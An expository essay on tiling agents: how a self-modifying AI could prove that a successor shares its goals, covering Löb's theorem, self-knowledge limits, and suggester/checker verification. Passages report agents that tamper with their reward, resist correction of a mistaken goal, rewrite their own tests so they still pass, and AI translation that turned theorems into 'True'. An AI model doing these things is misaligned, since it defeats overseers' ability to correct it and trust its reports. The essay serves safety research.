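# How an agent could prove that a copy of itself shares its goals, with limited logic and computation

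## The problem and the logic it uses

A computer program that can write programs can also write and run a copy of itself, or a slightly altered version. If its designers built it to bring about a particular result, the second program might not work toward that result too. Running the second program to find out is risky when a mistake could be serious or impossible to undo. A small group of logicians and AI researchers, most of them at or close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, has studied a stricter requirement, that the first program must prove the second will serve the same goal before starting it.

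An agent's ability to prove that a copy shares its goals can be limited by *strength*, which is how much its axioms allow it to prove, or by *computation*, which is the time and memory needed to find, write and check proofs. The limit on strength is more surprising. The obvious argument implies that an agent cannot prove shared goals even for an exact copy that reasons from the same axioms, and faster hardware does not help.

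An agent is a program that chooses actions to reach a goal. A *parent* is an agent that builds another agent, called its *successor*. A *copy* is a successor that runs the same code as its parent or a slightly changed version. The *tiling agents* entry in the encyclopedia on LessWrong, the web forum where much of this work first appeared, describes agents that create similar or slightly better versions of themselves, which do the same in turn, in a repeating pattern. Researchers call the property they want *tiling*, after this pattern. An agent has it if its rule for choosing actions approves successors that follow the same rule, without end. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Marcello Herreshoff introduced such agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (October 2013), the central paper on the subject.

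Let G be the result the agent wants, and let the default outcome be the harmless state that holds if no agent acts. For example, suppose two memory registers hold 0, and the goal is to fill them with two numbers whose sum is 8 and whose product is 12. Only 2 and 6 work. Success pays $20, untouched registers pay nothing, and any other contents cost $1,000. An agent that guesses must be right about 98% of the time to do as well as an agent that does nothing.

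A parent that fills the registers itself needs only a little arithmetic. If it builds a copy to do the writing, it must prove that if it builds this copy, the registers will end up holding 2 and 6 or will still hold 0. In symbols, this is B → (G ∨ D), where B means "the parent builds this copy" and D is the default outcome. The formula includes D because the copy may fail to find any action it can justify, in which case it does nothing, which forgoes $20 but loses no money.

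The same demand can be adapted to goals that come in degrees. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with a fallback policy, which can be as simple as "do nothing". The agent may take another action only if it has a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. Such a proof guarantees that the agent does no worse than the fallback, but not that it does anything useful.

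In the register world, the parent could trace the copy's program line by line to see which numbers it will write. Tracing does not help when the successor is faster than its parent or will meet situations the parent cannot list in advance, which are the cases people care about. In those cases, the parent has to reason from the copy's rule for choosing actions, without knowing the actions.

### Rewriting oneself is building a successor

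Fallenstein and Soares treat an agent that edits its own code the same way as one that builds a second machine. In their model, an action determines both what the agent does to the world and what code it will run afterwards, so rewriting itself amounts to building a successor and handing control to it. Carrying on unchanged is the special case in which the successor is identical to the agent.

A parent that cannot show that an exact copy of itself is safe cannot justify even a trivial change to its program. Suppose it wants to change one constant, such as the number of theorems it checks before giving up. An argument that the edited program is safe would, with almost no changes, also show that the unedited program is safe. So if the parent has no such argument for the unedited program, it has none for the edited one.

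The first of two tempting workarounds is to give the agent a special rule that approves any program provably equivalent to its own. A program can contain a full description of its own source code, so such a rule is possible, and it works in simple games. People tried it in the discussion of Benja Fallenstein's forum post *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* (2012). Yudkowsky objected there that the rule makes the agent trust "modify self" more than "do something in the environment". If the agent built the same program out of transistors on a workbench, that copy would get no special treatment. The agent would be arbitrarily giving physical processes inside it a different amount of mathematical trust from those outside it.

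The other way out is to keep part of the agent fixed. A participant in the discussion under *AI reflection problem*, a forum summary of the question, proposed an outer program that never changes and an inner program that acts. The outer program searches for proofs that some new inner program would do better, and swaps it in when it finds one. Nothing should then need to rewrite the outer program. But the proposer also saw that the outer program runs on hardware in the same world the inner program acts on, so the inner program could wreck that hardware "with its mining claws". To take this danger into account, the outer program must reason about what the inner program might do to it, which means reasoning about itself again. The design is still reasonable for software isolated from the world, but for an agent that is part of its own environment, the case Fallenstein and Soares have in mind,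 the problem reappears in the outer program.

### Theories, proofs and the box

*Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem for Computer Users*, a university text, describes a formal system as two sets of rules. The first is for writing statements as strings of symbols. The second is for establishing some of those statements as theorems, and it consists of axioms, which one may write down at any time, and rules for deriving new lines from old ones. Such a system is called a *theory* for short. A parent's proof is a finite list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule.

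The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, a theory of the whole numbers, which are written as 0, S0, SS0 and so on, where S means "the next number after". Its two axioms for addition are x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y). The proof that 1 + 1 = 2 starts with S0 + S0. The second axiom turns this into S(S0 + 0), and the first turns S0 + 0 into S0, which gives SS0. The proof that 2 + 6 = 8 works the same way but uses the second axiom six times. The set theory ZF is much stronger than PA, and mathematicians can carry out nearly all of ordinary mathematics in it.

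The parent needs to reason about proofs, but PA is about numbers. Kurt Gödel connected the two in 1931 by coding formulas as numbers. Each symbol gets a number, for instance 1 for "0" and 3 for "=". The formula 0 = 0 then becomes the sequence 1, 3, 1, and using these as exponents on successive primes gives 2¹ × 3³ × 5¹ = 270. Since 270 has only one prime factorisation, anyone can recover the formula from it. A proof is a list of formulas, so it gets a number too. This makes "p codes a proof of the formula with number n" a relation between two numbers, which a program can test and PA can express.

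Logicians write □φ for "there is a number that codes a proof of φ", or more briefly "φ is provable", and add a subscript when it matters which theory supplies the proof. If φ is "the registers will hold 2 and 6", then φ is about registers, but □φ is about the existence of a certain string of symbols. Inferring φ from □φ therefore needs a justification.

A theory is *consistent* if it never proves a contradiction such as 0 = 1, and *sound* if everything it proves is true. Every sound theory is consistent, but a consistent theory can be unsound. For example, if PA is consistent, then adding the axiom "PA contains a contradiction" produces a theory that is also consistent (by a theorem of Gödel's), although the new axiom is false. An agent reasoning in this theory could prove that a program searching PA for a contradiction will eventually halt, and could make achieving G depend on the program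 halting. The program would never halt, so the agent would wait forever even though its theory is consistent. A parent therefore needs to know more than that its copy's theory is consistent before it can conclude that what the copy proves is true.

The agent would like to know that whatever this theory proves is true. No single sentence of arithmetic can express that because, as Alfred Tarski showed, the language of arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. The usual substitute is the *soundness schema*, the collection of statements □φ → φ, one for each formula φ. Consistency is only one instance of the schema, the one where φ is 0 = 1, because "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to the claim that the theory is consistent.

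The natural argument for trusting a copy starts with the copy's code. By reading it, the parent can establish that the copy writes to the registers only after checking a proof that doing so leads to G. So if the copy writes, "writing leads to G" is provable in the copy's theory. Therefore writing leads to G. If the copy does not write, the default outcome holds, so the parent has what it needs in either case.

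The argument depends on the "therefore", which is an instance of the soundness schema for the copy's theory. A human observer who believes that theory is sound will readily accept the step. But Fallenstein and Soares want the agent itself to justify its successor by the argument its designers used, so the parent's own theory must prove the schema. By Löb's theorem, it cannot do so when parent and copy share a consistent theory.

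The problem arises with proofs that nobody has seen yet. If the copy hands over a finished proof of φ, the parent can check it line by line and conclude φ without the schema. But as one participant in the *AI reflection problem* discussion pointed out, a parent deciding whether to build the copy must be confident beforehand about every proof the copy might ever act on.

### Strength and computation

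Checking a proof is routine work. A program goes down the list and confirms that each line is an axiom or follows by a rule, and the effort grows modestly with the length of the list. Finding a proof is another matter. With an alphabet of 20 symbols there are 20¹⁰⁰ strings of length 100, more than 10¹³⁰, and a blind search might have to go through most of them to find the one that is a proof. If the statement has no proof at all, an open-ended search never stops. Fallenstein and Soares accordingly split their agent in two. A clever *suggester*, which nobody has to trust, proposes actions together with proofs, and a simple *checker* verifies each proof before the agent does anything. (They call the second part the verifier.)

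The strength of an agent's logic determines which proofs exist, and its computation determines which of those it can find. Fallenstein's 2012 post describes a game in which the player has an enormous amount of computation but its logic is still too weak. In each round, a host shows the player a computer program, and the player can take the winnings, self-destruct, or double the score and let that program make the next move. A sensible player doubles only if the program will never self-destruct or hand control to another program that might.

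Fallenstein defines a series of players called AI(0), AI(1), AI(2) and so on. AI(n) looks through the first 3^^^3 theorems of a theory PA(n) and doubles if one of them is "this program is safe". PA(0) is Peano arithmetic, and each later theory adds to the one before it that theory's soundness schema. The number 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power 3 to the power 3, more than seven trillion levels high, so nobody could blame a failure on lack of computing time. AI(7) will double when the host shows it AI(6), since PA(7) includes the statement that whatever PA(6) proves is true. Shown a duplicate of itself, AI(7) has no such statement to use, and this reasoning fails. Even if the host kindly presents the players in descending order, the run of doublings ends at AI(0), which in Fallenstein's words "has run out of math to believe in". (The post went on to propose a way round this, with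 a proof that Fallenstein later found to be faulty and replaced.)

An agent can also have enough logic but too little computation. A parent's theory might prove that a certain copy is safe, but the shortest proof might be too long to fit in the parent's memory. A bigger machine would fix that, but it wouldn't help AI(7), which lacks an axiom. Adding an axiom takes no computing time, but each new one raises the question of whether it is true. The two resources do affect each other, since a stronger theory can have far shorter proofs of the same theorem, as Gödel noticed in the 1930s. It is also possible that an agent which only handles proofs up to some fixed length would need less logical strength to trust itself. Logicians write □ₖφ for "φ has a proof of at most k symbols", and this statement behaves differently enough from □φ that the possibility is worth examining.

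### Where the question came from

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, a design for a machine that rewrites itself once it has a suitable proof, predates the MIRI work. Fallenstein and Soares model their agent closely on it, and they conclude that a Gödel machine meets the same difficulty when it tries to rewrite itself into another Gödel machine with the same theory. Fallenstein's post restates Yudkowsky's question of how, given Löb's theorem, an AI can replace itself with a better one that believes in as much mathematics as the original. Yudkowsky had raised this question on a mailing list about seven years before he presented it to a wider audience at the 2011 Singularity Summit.

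In March 2013, Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) introduced a proposal by Paul Christiano that uses probabilities. The only descriptions of the problem it could cite were that talk and Fallenstein's post, and the full treatment was still in preparation. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had done the original research, and Christiano and Mihaly Barasz helped refine it at two MIRI workshops, in November 2012 and April 2013.

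When Yudkowsky announced the draft *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), he called its content "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". He compares it to a description of how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power. Such a description is a long way from Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, but people who could not produce it would be too confused about chess to build a good player. He asks for proof because if each rewrite carries an independent chance of disaster, the total risk grows over many rewrites, whereas a proof from true axioms adds no such risk at each step. He also notes that early rewrites would take place inside a computer chip, a far more orderly environment than most. Fallenstein and Soares concede that formal logic is a bad tool for reasoning about the physical world, but defend it as a natural one for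 reasoning about source code.

One reader of the draft objected that there might be ten billion equally plausible models of a self-improving AI, so work on any single model would probably achieve nothing. He remarked that the Chinese economy also improves itself. Yudkowsky answered that he would gladly read a paper on an economy that builds another economy with the same basic prices. He argued that a definite formalism at least lets people say exactly what it cannot do, and he counted a list of such failings as progress. That is a fair defence of the paper as a starting point, but it doesn't answer the reader's objection, because it doesn't show that a real self-improving system would resemble the model.

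Later work describes the problem more broadly. MIRI's *New report* (2015) presents it as how an agent can reason reliably about its own future versions, in case they come to surpass human intelligence. Abram Demski, a researcher in the same tradition whose project description appears in *Seeking Collaborators*, treats it as part of the broader question of when one intelligence can trust another. In self-modification, the other intelligence is the agent's own later self, and Demski considers self-trust the bottleneck.

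## Making the copy and stating which goals it must share

Before a parent can prove anything about a copy of itself, it needs the text of its own program. This looks circular. A program that stored its full text inside itself would also have to store the stored text, and the text inside that, without end. The way out is to store an incomplete text and a rule for completing it. This program, in the language Python, prints itself exactly:

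```
data = 'data = %r\nsource = data %% data\nprint(source)'
source = data % data
print(source)
```

The first line stores a template of the whole program under the name `data`. In the template, `\n` stands for a line break, `%%` stands for a single percent sign, and `%r` marks a gap for text in quotation marks. The template contains all three lines except the quoted text in the first. The second line fills that gap with the template itself and stores the result as `source`, which matches the program character for character. The third line prints it.

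A programmer can change the last line, and the matching part of the template, so that instead of printing `source`, the program writes it to another machine and starts it there, or searches for a proof about it. Stephen Kleene proved the general version, the *recursion theorem*, in 1938. He showed that for any computable procedure that works on a program's text and some further input, there is a program that, given that input, does what the procedure would do with the program's own text. A programmer may therefore write "let p be my own source code" in any program.

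John von Neumann reached the same solution in the late 1940s while designing machines that build machines. His design has a constructor, which builds whatever a tape describes, and a copier, which duplicates the tape without interpreting it. The tape describes the constructor, the copier and the unit that controls them, but not the tape itself. The machine builds a new body from the tape, then copies the tape and attaches the copy to that body. In the Python program, `data % data` does both jobs by using the first `data` as a template and inserting the second as plain text.

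Copying a program takes time proportional to its length and requires no logic. But an agent can have the code without knowing that the code's conclusions are true.

### Knowing one's code and knowing one's truthfulness

*A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander 2014) examines how far a machine can know both its own code and that what it knows is true. The machine is a program that lists statements, and Kφ means "the machine knows φ". It knows every logically valid statement and every consequence of what it knows, and it knows that it knows them. Its knowledge is *factive* if everything it knows is true, meaning that Kφ → φ holds for each φ. This is the soundness schema with knowledge in place of proof. The machine may or may not know these statements itself.

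The logician William Reinhardt had shown that a machine of this kind cannot know both that its knowledge is factive, meaning that everything it knows is true, and which program it is. Suppose the machine knows both, and program number n lists exactly the things it knows. The trick behind self-printing programs produces a sentence g that amounts to "program n never lists g". Because the machine knows its code, it can reason that if program n lists g, then it knows g. It also knows that its knowledge is factive, so it can infer that g would then be true and program n would not list g. This contradiction lets the machine conclude that program n never lists g, which is g itself. The machine now knows g, so program n does list it, and the machine knows something false.

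A machine can know its own code or its own truthfulness without knowing the other. Reinhardt conjectured that a truthful machine could know that it is truthful and that it has some code, without knowing which code. Timothy Carlson proved this in 2000, using deep theorems about infinite ordinal numbers. Alexander proved that a machine can instead know its exact code, and know only true things, without knowing that it knows only true things. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) attributes the extra difficulty of Carlson's proof to his machines' knowledge of their own truthfulness.

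Alexander's construction uses Kleene's recursion theorem. For each number n, he writes down a set of axioms containing arithmetic, the rules of knowledge without knowledge of factivity, and the claim that program n lists what the machine knows. A computer can work out from n a program that lists every consequence of those axioms. By the recursion theorem, there is some n for which that program and program n list the same things. The claim about program n is true for this n, although it would be false for most other numbers.

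A parent that builds a copy from source code is in the same position as Alexander's machine. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) argues that a system that designs another presumably knows the other's code. Under Carlson's alternative, the parent would not know which program it was building, so it could hardly prove anything useful about that program.

The conflict extends to groups of machines. Alexander reports that a family of machines can know one another's exact codes if each knows the factivity only of those below it in some ordering, provided that no chain in the ordering descends forever. If a chain does descend forever, no such family exists, assuming the machines also know some elementary facts about computable ordinals. Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, compares this to a biological principle that no line of organisms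 can continue forever with only one parent in each generation. He proves that a measure, arguably of intelligence, falls whenever an idealised parent creates a child without help. The measure is based on notations for infinite ordinals, so a fall in it does not mean that the child is worse at practical tasks. The parent may also escape the limit if it knows the child's code only at its creation, before the child has learnt anything. Alexander's machines know every consequence of what they know, so these limits do not come from a lack of computing time.

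### Four meanings of "the same goal"

Even with the copy's code in hand, the parent must decide what the copy has to share with it. People use "the same goal" for at least four things. Two agents have the same *code* if their program texts match. They have the same *stored goal* if the part of memory that describes the wanted result has the same contents. They follow the same *rule of action* if they apply the same test to a proposed action, given whatever goal they store. They produce the same *results* if the world ends up in the same state whichever of them acts. Any two of these can come apart:

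| The agents share | They differ in | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Stored goal | Two thermostats run one program, with one set to 18 degrees and the other to 22. |
| Code | Rule of action | The test "7/2 is greater than 3" fails under version 2 of Python, which rounds the answer down to 3, and passes under version 3, which gives 3.5. |
| Code | Results | Two robots run the program "keep me charged" and compete for one charger. |
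| Stored goal | Rule of action | Both agents want the registers to hold 2 and 6. One writes only after checking a proof, and the other writes its best guess. |
| Stored goal | Results | Both agents want the registers to hold 2 and 6, but one has a wrong map of the memory and writes to other registers. |
| Rule of action | Results | Both agents act only on a checked proof. One finds a proof, and the other runs out of memory and does nothing. |

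The reverse is just as common. A faster proof checker may share no code with the old one but accept exactly the same proofs. An agent that guesses 2 and 6 gets the same result this time as one that proves them, but may not next time.

The two robots show that an exact copy can have a different goal. Their programs are identical, but "me" refers to a different body in each, and a rule that approved all exact copies would approve this one. If the designer replaced "me" with the first body's serial number, both robots would work to keep that body charged. Words such as "here", "now" and "my owner" need to be replaced in the same way. The parent has to state the goal in terms that refer to the same things whichever machine is running the program. The goal in the register example meets this condition as long as it doesn't identify the two registers as "the ones attached to this machine".

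People ultimately care about results, but by Rice's theorem no general method can determine what every program will do from its code. Work on tiling therefore focuses on the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. *Seeking Collaborators* gives a slightly more general definition, in which a set of properties tiles if its presence in both predecessor and successor guarantees that no self-modification will change those properties. The rest of the code can change, so the agent can still improve.

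### Copies that demand more

Even if the parent states its goal G exactly, the copy can have additional goals. Suppose the copy acts only if it has a proof that its action will achieve both G and H, where H is the condition that a third register holds 100. Any action that achieves both also achieves G, so the parent can still prove that the copy leads to G or the default outcome. The parent then has no grounds for rejecting the copy, although the copy does not share its goal in any ordinary sense.

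The extra requirement may make the copy less useful. If the third register is broken, the copy does nothing, whereas the parent would still have filled the first two and earned its $20. H may also be harmful in a way that G doesn't cover. If the third register controls a pump, for example, the parent has proved nothing about the pump. Each copy can also build another with a further requirement. After enough generations, two of the requirements may contradict each other, and the resulting agent never acts. That agent still passes the parent's test, because the default outcome is one of the permitted results.

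The parent could also require the copy to act whenever the parent would have acted. That excludes the copy that insists on the third register, but it makes the parent's task much harder, because the parent must now prove that the copy's search for a justified action will succeed, not just that the copy checks its proofs. Alternatively, the parent could compare successors by how well they serve the goal and choose the best. An extra requirement then lowers a copy's ranking if it reduces the expected score, but a copy with a requirement that doesn't reduce the score can still be chosen.

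### Why freezing the goal is not enough

Storing the goal in memory that the agent cannot rewrite does not guarantee that the agent will keep pursuing it. Suppose the frozen text states the goal for registers 1 and 2. If the agent renumbers the registers while rewriting another part of its program, the stored goal stays the same, but the agent will fill the wrong registers, at a cost of $1,000. How the agent acts on the stored text depends on the code that reads it, the sensors that supply the facts it mentions, and the procedure that turns it into actions. The designer could freeze all of these too, but the agent would then have little left to improve.

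*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) has a related gap in its chess example. The agent plays through a text interface, and its *utility function*, the formula that scores outcomes, returns the reward that the chess program reports. The agent could keep this utility function and still get high rewards without winning, by altering the chess program. Everitt and colleagues note that their results do not rule this out. The results address the more direct danger that the agent will replace the utility function itself.

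### Which goal should judge the successor

If a successor can have a different goal from its parent, the parent needs to know which goal to judge the successor by. Everitt and colleagues answer this for agents that maximise expected utility. In their model, as in Fallenstein and Soares's, each action also determines what will run next. Here that is a *policy*, a complete rule for choosing actions. In a second version, the agent instead chooses its next utility function, which determines the new policy. A utility function gives each step a score between 0 and 1. The agent adds up the scores over an endless future, giving each step γ times the weight of the one before, where γ is between 0 and 1. The highest possible total is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9.

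Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent, which differ in which utility function scores the future and in whose policy the agent expects to be followed. A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. Everitt and colleagues prove that its best plan is to install a utility function that returns 1 whatever happens, since this reaches the maximum total. In the chess example, a bug in the interface lets the agent issue a command that makes this change. If honest play would bring 0.5 per step and γ is 0.9, the agent values honest play at 5 and the change at 10. After the change, the agent has no reason to play well. The result still holds if the agent correctly predicts how its later versions will behave.

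An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function but assumes that its present policy will keep making the decisions, whatever policy it installs. It therefore assigns the same value to two actions that make the same move in the world but install different policies, so it has no motive either to damage itself or to avoid doing so. The theorem assumes that policies do not depend on the record of earlier modifications. A machine built on the assumption that its actions cannot affect its own workings would typically be ignorant in this sense. Everitt and colleagues mention a Mars rover that accidentally modifies itself by running into a rock and damaging its computer.

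A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but it takes into account that whatever policy it installs will make the later choices. If such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts will also choose optimally, as judged by the original utility function. The proof is by induction. Suppose a proposed new policy would choose worse than the original after some observation. The agent assigns every observation a positive probability, so installing that policy would lower the expected total, and the agent won't do it. The policy it installs is therefore optimal by the same standard, and the same argument applies to the next change. In the chess example, a later self that no longer cared about winning might earn only 0.1 per step, so the realistic agent would value the change at about 1, compared with 5 for playing on.

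Bill Hibbard proved in 2012 that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. The newer theorem covers every optimal policy, including those that settle ties arbitrarily, so the result doesn't depend on which one the agent picks. It also allows for harmless changes, such as a rewrite that makes the program faster.

The theorem confirms that the goal in the parent's proof must be the parent's own. If the parent instead asked whether the copy would satisfy the copy's goal, a copy satisfied with anything would pass. But the theorem assumes that the agent chooses optimally and knows what every possible modification would do, whereas a parent with limited logic and computation has to work out what its successor will do. It also assumes that neither the agent's beliefs about the world nor its utility function depends on which modifications it has made. Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly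 tautological" that realistic agents perform well by the original standard. The guarantee also covers only the histories that actually arise, so a later policy may choose badly in situations that should never come up.

An agent that faithfully preserves its goals also preserves any mistakes in them. If the designers got the initial utility function wrong, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the function to change as the agent learns, the agent may rewrite itself so that it stops learning. It may also remove a routine that makes it explore, because exploration usually lowers expected utility in the short run.

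### When the agent can edit its own test of sameness

A realistic agent judges every successor by one fixed standard. *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (Perrier, 2026) considers systems that can rewrite both their own parts and the tests they use to recognise those parts. Suppose an agent identifies its goal module as the part that answers 100 test questions correctly, and a rewrite changes both the module and the questions. The new module answers the new questions correctly, so the new agent reports that its goal has survived, even though the module might have failed the original questions.

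Perrier models this with three operations on a system's states. U updates the system, D applies the tests that tell its features apart, and R produces its description of itself. The difference UD − DU, written [U, D], is zero when the order of U and D doesn't matter. Perrier shows that if R is built from D and operations whose order with U doesn't matter, using sums and products, then [U, R] is a sum of terms that each contain [U, D]. So if the order of updating and testing matters, the order of updating and self-description generally matters too. Updating the old description then gives a different result from describing the updated system, and the difference is [U, R] applied to the state.

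The word "generally" is needed because the terms in the sum can cancel, and even when they don't, some states may show no difference. The theorem also does not apply to systems that identify their parts in other ways, for instance by externally fixed labels. Perrier lists DGM-style systems, which rewrite themselves and measure the result on benchmarks, as having a fixed benchmark base, but also names the DGM as a system that can alter its tests. The classification evidently depends on which part of a system one examines. More importantly for a parent, a mismatch between two self-descriptions doesn't show that the goal has changed. The algebra shows only that a system's own report is unreliable once the system can rewrite the tests behind it, not that the system's identity has broken down.

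If an agent makes two altered copies of itself, both may pass its test for being the same agent, and Perrier argues that only a rule from outside the system can decide between them. A parent concerned with goals doesn't need to decide which copy is really itself, because it only needs to know whether building each one leads to G or the default outcome, by a standard it fixed before the rewrite. Perrier describes the Gödel machine as working this way, since it keeps the background for its proofs of benefit fixed. As a result, the machine cannot improve that part of itself. If it could, it would need another evaluator to approve the change, and the chain of evaluators would eventually have to end with one that nothing else approves.

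## Proving how the copy will choose without running it

Once the parent has a standard for judging a copy, it has to find out what the copy would do. In the register task, it could simulate the copy. The copy's program takes no input there, so it has only one possible run, which the parent would see end with 2 and 6.

A parent runs short of computing power when it tries to simulate a more capable successor. Following every step of a program takes at least as much computation as running it. If the successor's machine is a thousand times faster than the parent's, the parent needs at least 1,000 seconds to follow one second of the successor's work. If the successor judges its own successors by simulation, the parent must simulate those simulations too, with another layer for each generation.

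The number of cases the parent must simulate grows exponentially with the number of bits the copy reads from its sensors. Suppose the copy does not know the required sum and product in advance but reads them from a 20-bit sensor, with ten bits for each number. The sensor has 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible readings, and the parent must simulate the copy once for each. At one second per run, that takes about 12 days. If the copy takes two readings and its second choice can depend on both, there are 2⁴⁰ cases, which would take about 35,000 years to simulate. The copy faces only one of those cases and finishes in two seconds. Testing a random sample of readings instead would probably miss a rare fault. If the copy goes wrong on only one of the 2²⁰ single readings, testing 10,000 of them at random has about a 1% chance of revealing the fault.

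Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's alternative is the *Vingean principle*, named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who found he could not write convincingly about characters far more intelligent than himself. Under this principle, the parent reasons about all the copy's possible actions at once and does not predict a particular one. In their formulas, the copy's actions appear only after the words "for every action". Similarly, Deep Blue's programmers could not have predicted its moves against the world champion without being as good at chess as it was, but they knew what every move would be for because they had written the procedure that chose the moves.

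For the copy with the sensor, the parent would try to prove that, whatever the reading, the copy writes a pair of numbers only after checking a proof that the pair fits that reading. The parent's argument takes the same few lines for a 200-bit sensor as for a 20-bit one.

### The parent's proof, line by line

In the original task, with a sum of 8 and a product of 12, the part of the copy's program that matters could look like this:

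```
action, proof = suggest()
if check(proof, leads_to_G(action)):
    perform(action)
```

The first line gets a proposed action and a supposed proof. The second line writes out the formula "if the copy performs this action, then G" and checks whether the supposed proof proves it. The program reaches the third line, the only one that can change the registers, only if the check succeeds.

The parent wants to show that if it builds this copy, the result will be G or the default outcome D. Assuming that it builds the copy, it can argue as follows, with m and n standing for any two numbers:

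| Line | Claim | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The copy writes some pair of numbers or writes nothing. | Logic |
| 2 | If it writes nothing, the registers still hold 0, which is D. | Description of the machine |
| 3 | If it writes m and n, `check` has accepted a proof of "if the copy writes m and n, then G". | The copy's code |
| 4 | Whatever `check` accepts is a genuine proof in the copy's theory. | Correctness of `check` |
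| 5 | So if the copy writes m and n, its theory proves "if the copy writes m and n, then G". | Lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | So if the copy writes m and n, then G. | **Missing** |
| 7 | G or D. | Lines 1, 2 and 6 |

To get from line 5 to line 6, the parent needs the soundness schema for the copy's theory. If the parent and copy share that theory, Löb's theorem implies that the parent can't prove the schema.

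The gap remains even when the arithmetic is trivial. The parent can work out that 3 × 5 is 15, so writing 3 and 5 would fail, but this doesn't prove that the copy won't write them. The copy would write them if its theory proved that doing so leads to G, and nothing in lines 1 to 5 rules out such a proof.

The parent must also show that nothing else can change the registers, including a stray write from another part of the copy's program. It doesn't have to show that `suggest` ever finishes, because a copy that searches forever never writes, and line 2 covers that case. If the copy may build successors of its own, `check` must also accept proofs of "G or D", since no parent can guarantee that its successor will find an action. The argument otherwise stays the same.

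### Suggester and checker

The advantage of dividing an agent into a suggester and a checker is that the parent's proof doesn't need any claim about how `suggest` works. The suggester can be a neural network with billions of parameters or a program that prints random symbols. If its proofs are bad, the checker rejects them and the copy does nothing. The parent therefore has to verify only the checker and the few lines of code that connect it to the action, although the copy's usefulness depends almost entirely on the suggester.

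Researchers now build systems like this to prove theorems. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, used Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent, as the suggester. The checker was the kernel of Coq, the small core of a long-established program for writing and verifying proofs. They took 4,257 lemmas from Iris, a logic for reasoning about programs that run at the same time and share memory, and deleted the proofs but kept the statements. The agent proved all of them again in about 380 hours of model time. The kernel accepted its first attempt for 79% of the lemmas, and no lemma needed more than 28 retries.

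The kernel alone would not have been enough, because Coq has a command that marks a lemma as admitted without proof, and a file can also introduce an axiom that asserts what the agent should prove. Kan and colleagues therefore added checks that block both loopholes, confirm that no target lemma has disappeared or changed, and stop the agent from deleting files. A copy's suggester needs similar confinement, because line 3 of the parent's proof is false if the suggester can write to the registers directly or edit the checker.

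A checker can also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how one expert, directing many AI agents in parallel, moved the core of CompCert from Rocq (formerly Coq) to Lean, another proof system. CompCert is a C compiler that comes with a proof that its output behaves as the source program prescribes. The translated files compiled without errors, but the first audit found that 1,091 theorem statements had turned into "True", which anyone can prove in one step. The copy's program above avoids this danger because the trusted part writes the formula "if the copy performs this action, then G", and the suggester supplies only the action and the proof.

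The division may also save the parent work when it changes its design. Proving line 4 means showing that whenever `check` accepts a string for a formula, the string is a proof of that formula. If the copy keeps the same checker on the same kind of machine, the parent can reuse the old proof. A new suggester needs no proof as long as it stays confined. A faster checker needs a new correctness proof, but the parent can keep the rest of its argument, which relies only on what `check` guarantees.

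CompCert already works this way. It translates a program in a series of passes, each with its own correctness proof, and these proofs combine into one theorem about the whole compiler. An engineer can rewrite one pass and keep the proofs of the others if the new pass meets the same specification. CompCert also has an untrusted routine that suggests which processor register will hold each value, and a verified validator that checks every suggestion.

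Wang and colleagues then let an AI model modify the Lean version for 24 hours, on the condition that the theorem about the whole compiler remain proved. The model produced 106 altered compilers that built successfully with complete proofs. Test programs compiled with the selected one ran in 11.7% less time than with the original CompCert, although part of that difference existed before the modifications began. This is close to what a parent does when it approves an improved copy, except that the compiler takes no part in approving its own replacement. Reuse also has limits, because many proofs can depend on one shared definition, and changing that definition means repairing them all.

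### Rice's theorem and the freedom to refuse

No general method can determine, for every program, whether it is safe for a parent to build. For any program p, one can write a new program that first runs p and then writes 3 and 5 to the registers. The new program does damage if and only if p eventually halts. A method that recognised every harmful program would therefore also determine which programs halt, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953 to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or that none have.

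This limits a judge who must rule on any program it is given, but a builder can choose which program to write. For example, a program might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and write 3 and 5 if it finds one. Whether this program is safe depends on Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem since 1742. A parent that wants the registers filled has no reason to build it, because the parent can instead write a program in the check-then-act form, whose structure shows why it is safe. Human programmers likewise do not write random code and then check whether it works. The drawback is that the parent must reject some good designs it cannot understand, perhaps including fast ones.

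### Candidates that react to the test

The problem is harder if whatever proposes the modifications can anticipate the test. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies an automated gate that decides whether a program q should replace the current program p. The gate can be a test suite, a reward model or a proof checker, but it must always finish with a yes or a no. A program scores 1 if it halts and outputs 1 on input 0, and scores 0 otherwise. The gate is *sound* if it approves only replacements that raise the score, and *complete* if it approves every replacement that does.

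They prove that no gate is both sound and complete. Let p be a program that scores 0. By Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets a program use its own source code, there is a program q that runs the gate on the pair (p, q), then outputs 0 if the gate approves q and 1 if the gate rejects it. If the gate approves q, then q is no improvement on p, so the gate is unsound. If the gate rejects q, then q is an improvement, so the gate is incomplete. In the register world, q would write 3 and 5 if the parent's test approved it, and 2 and 6 if the test rejected it.

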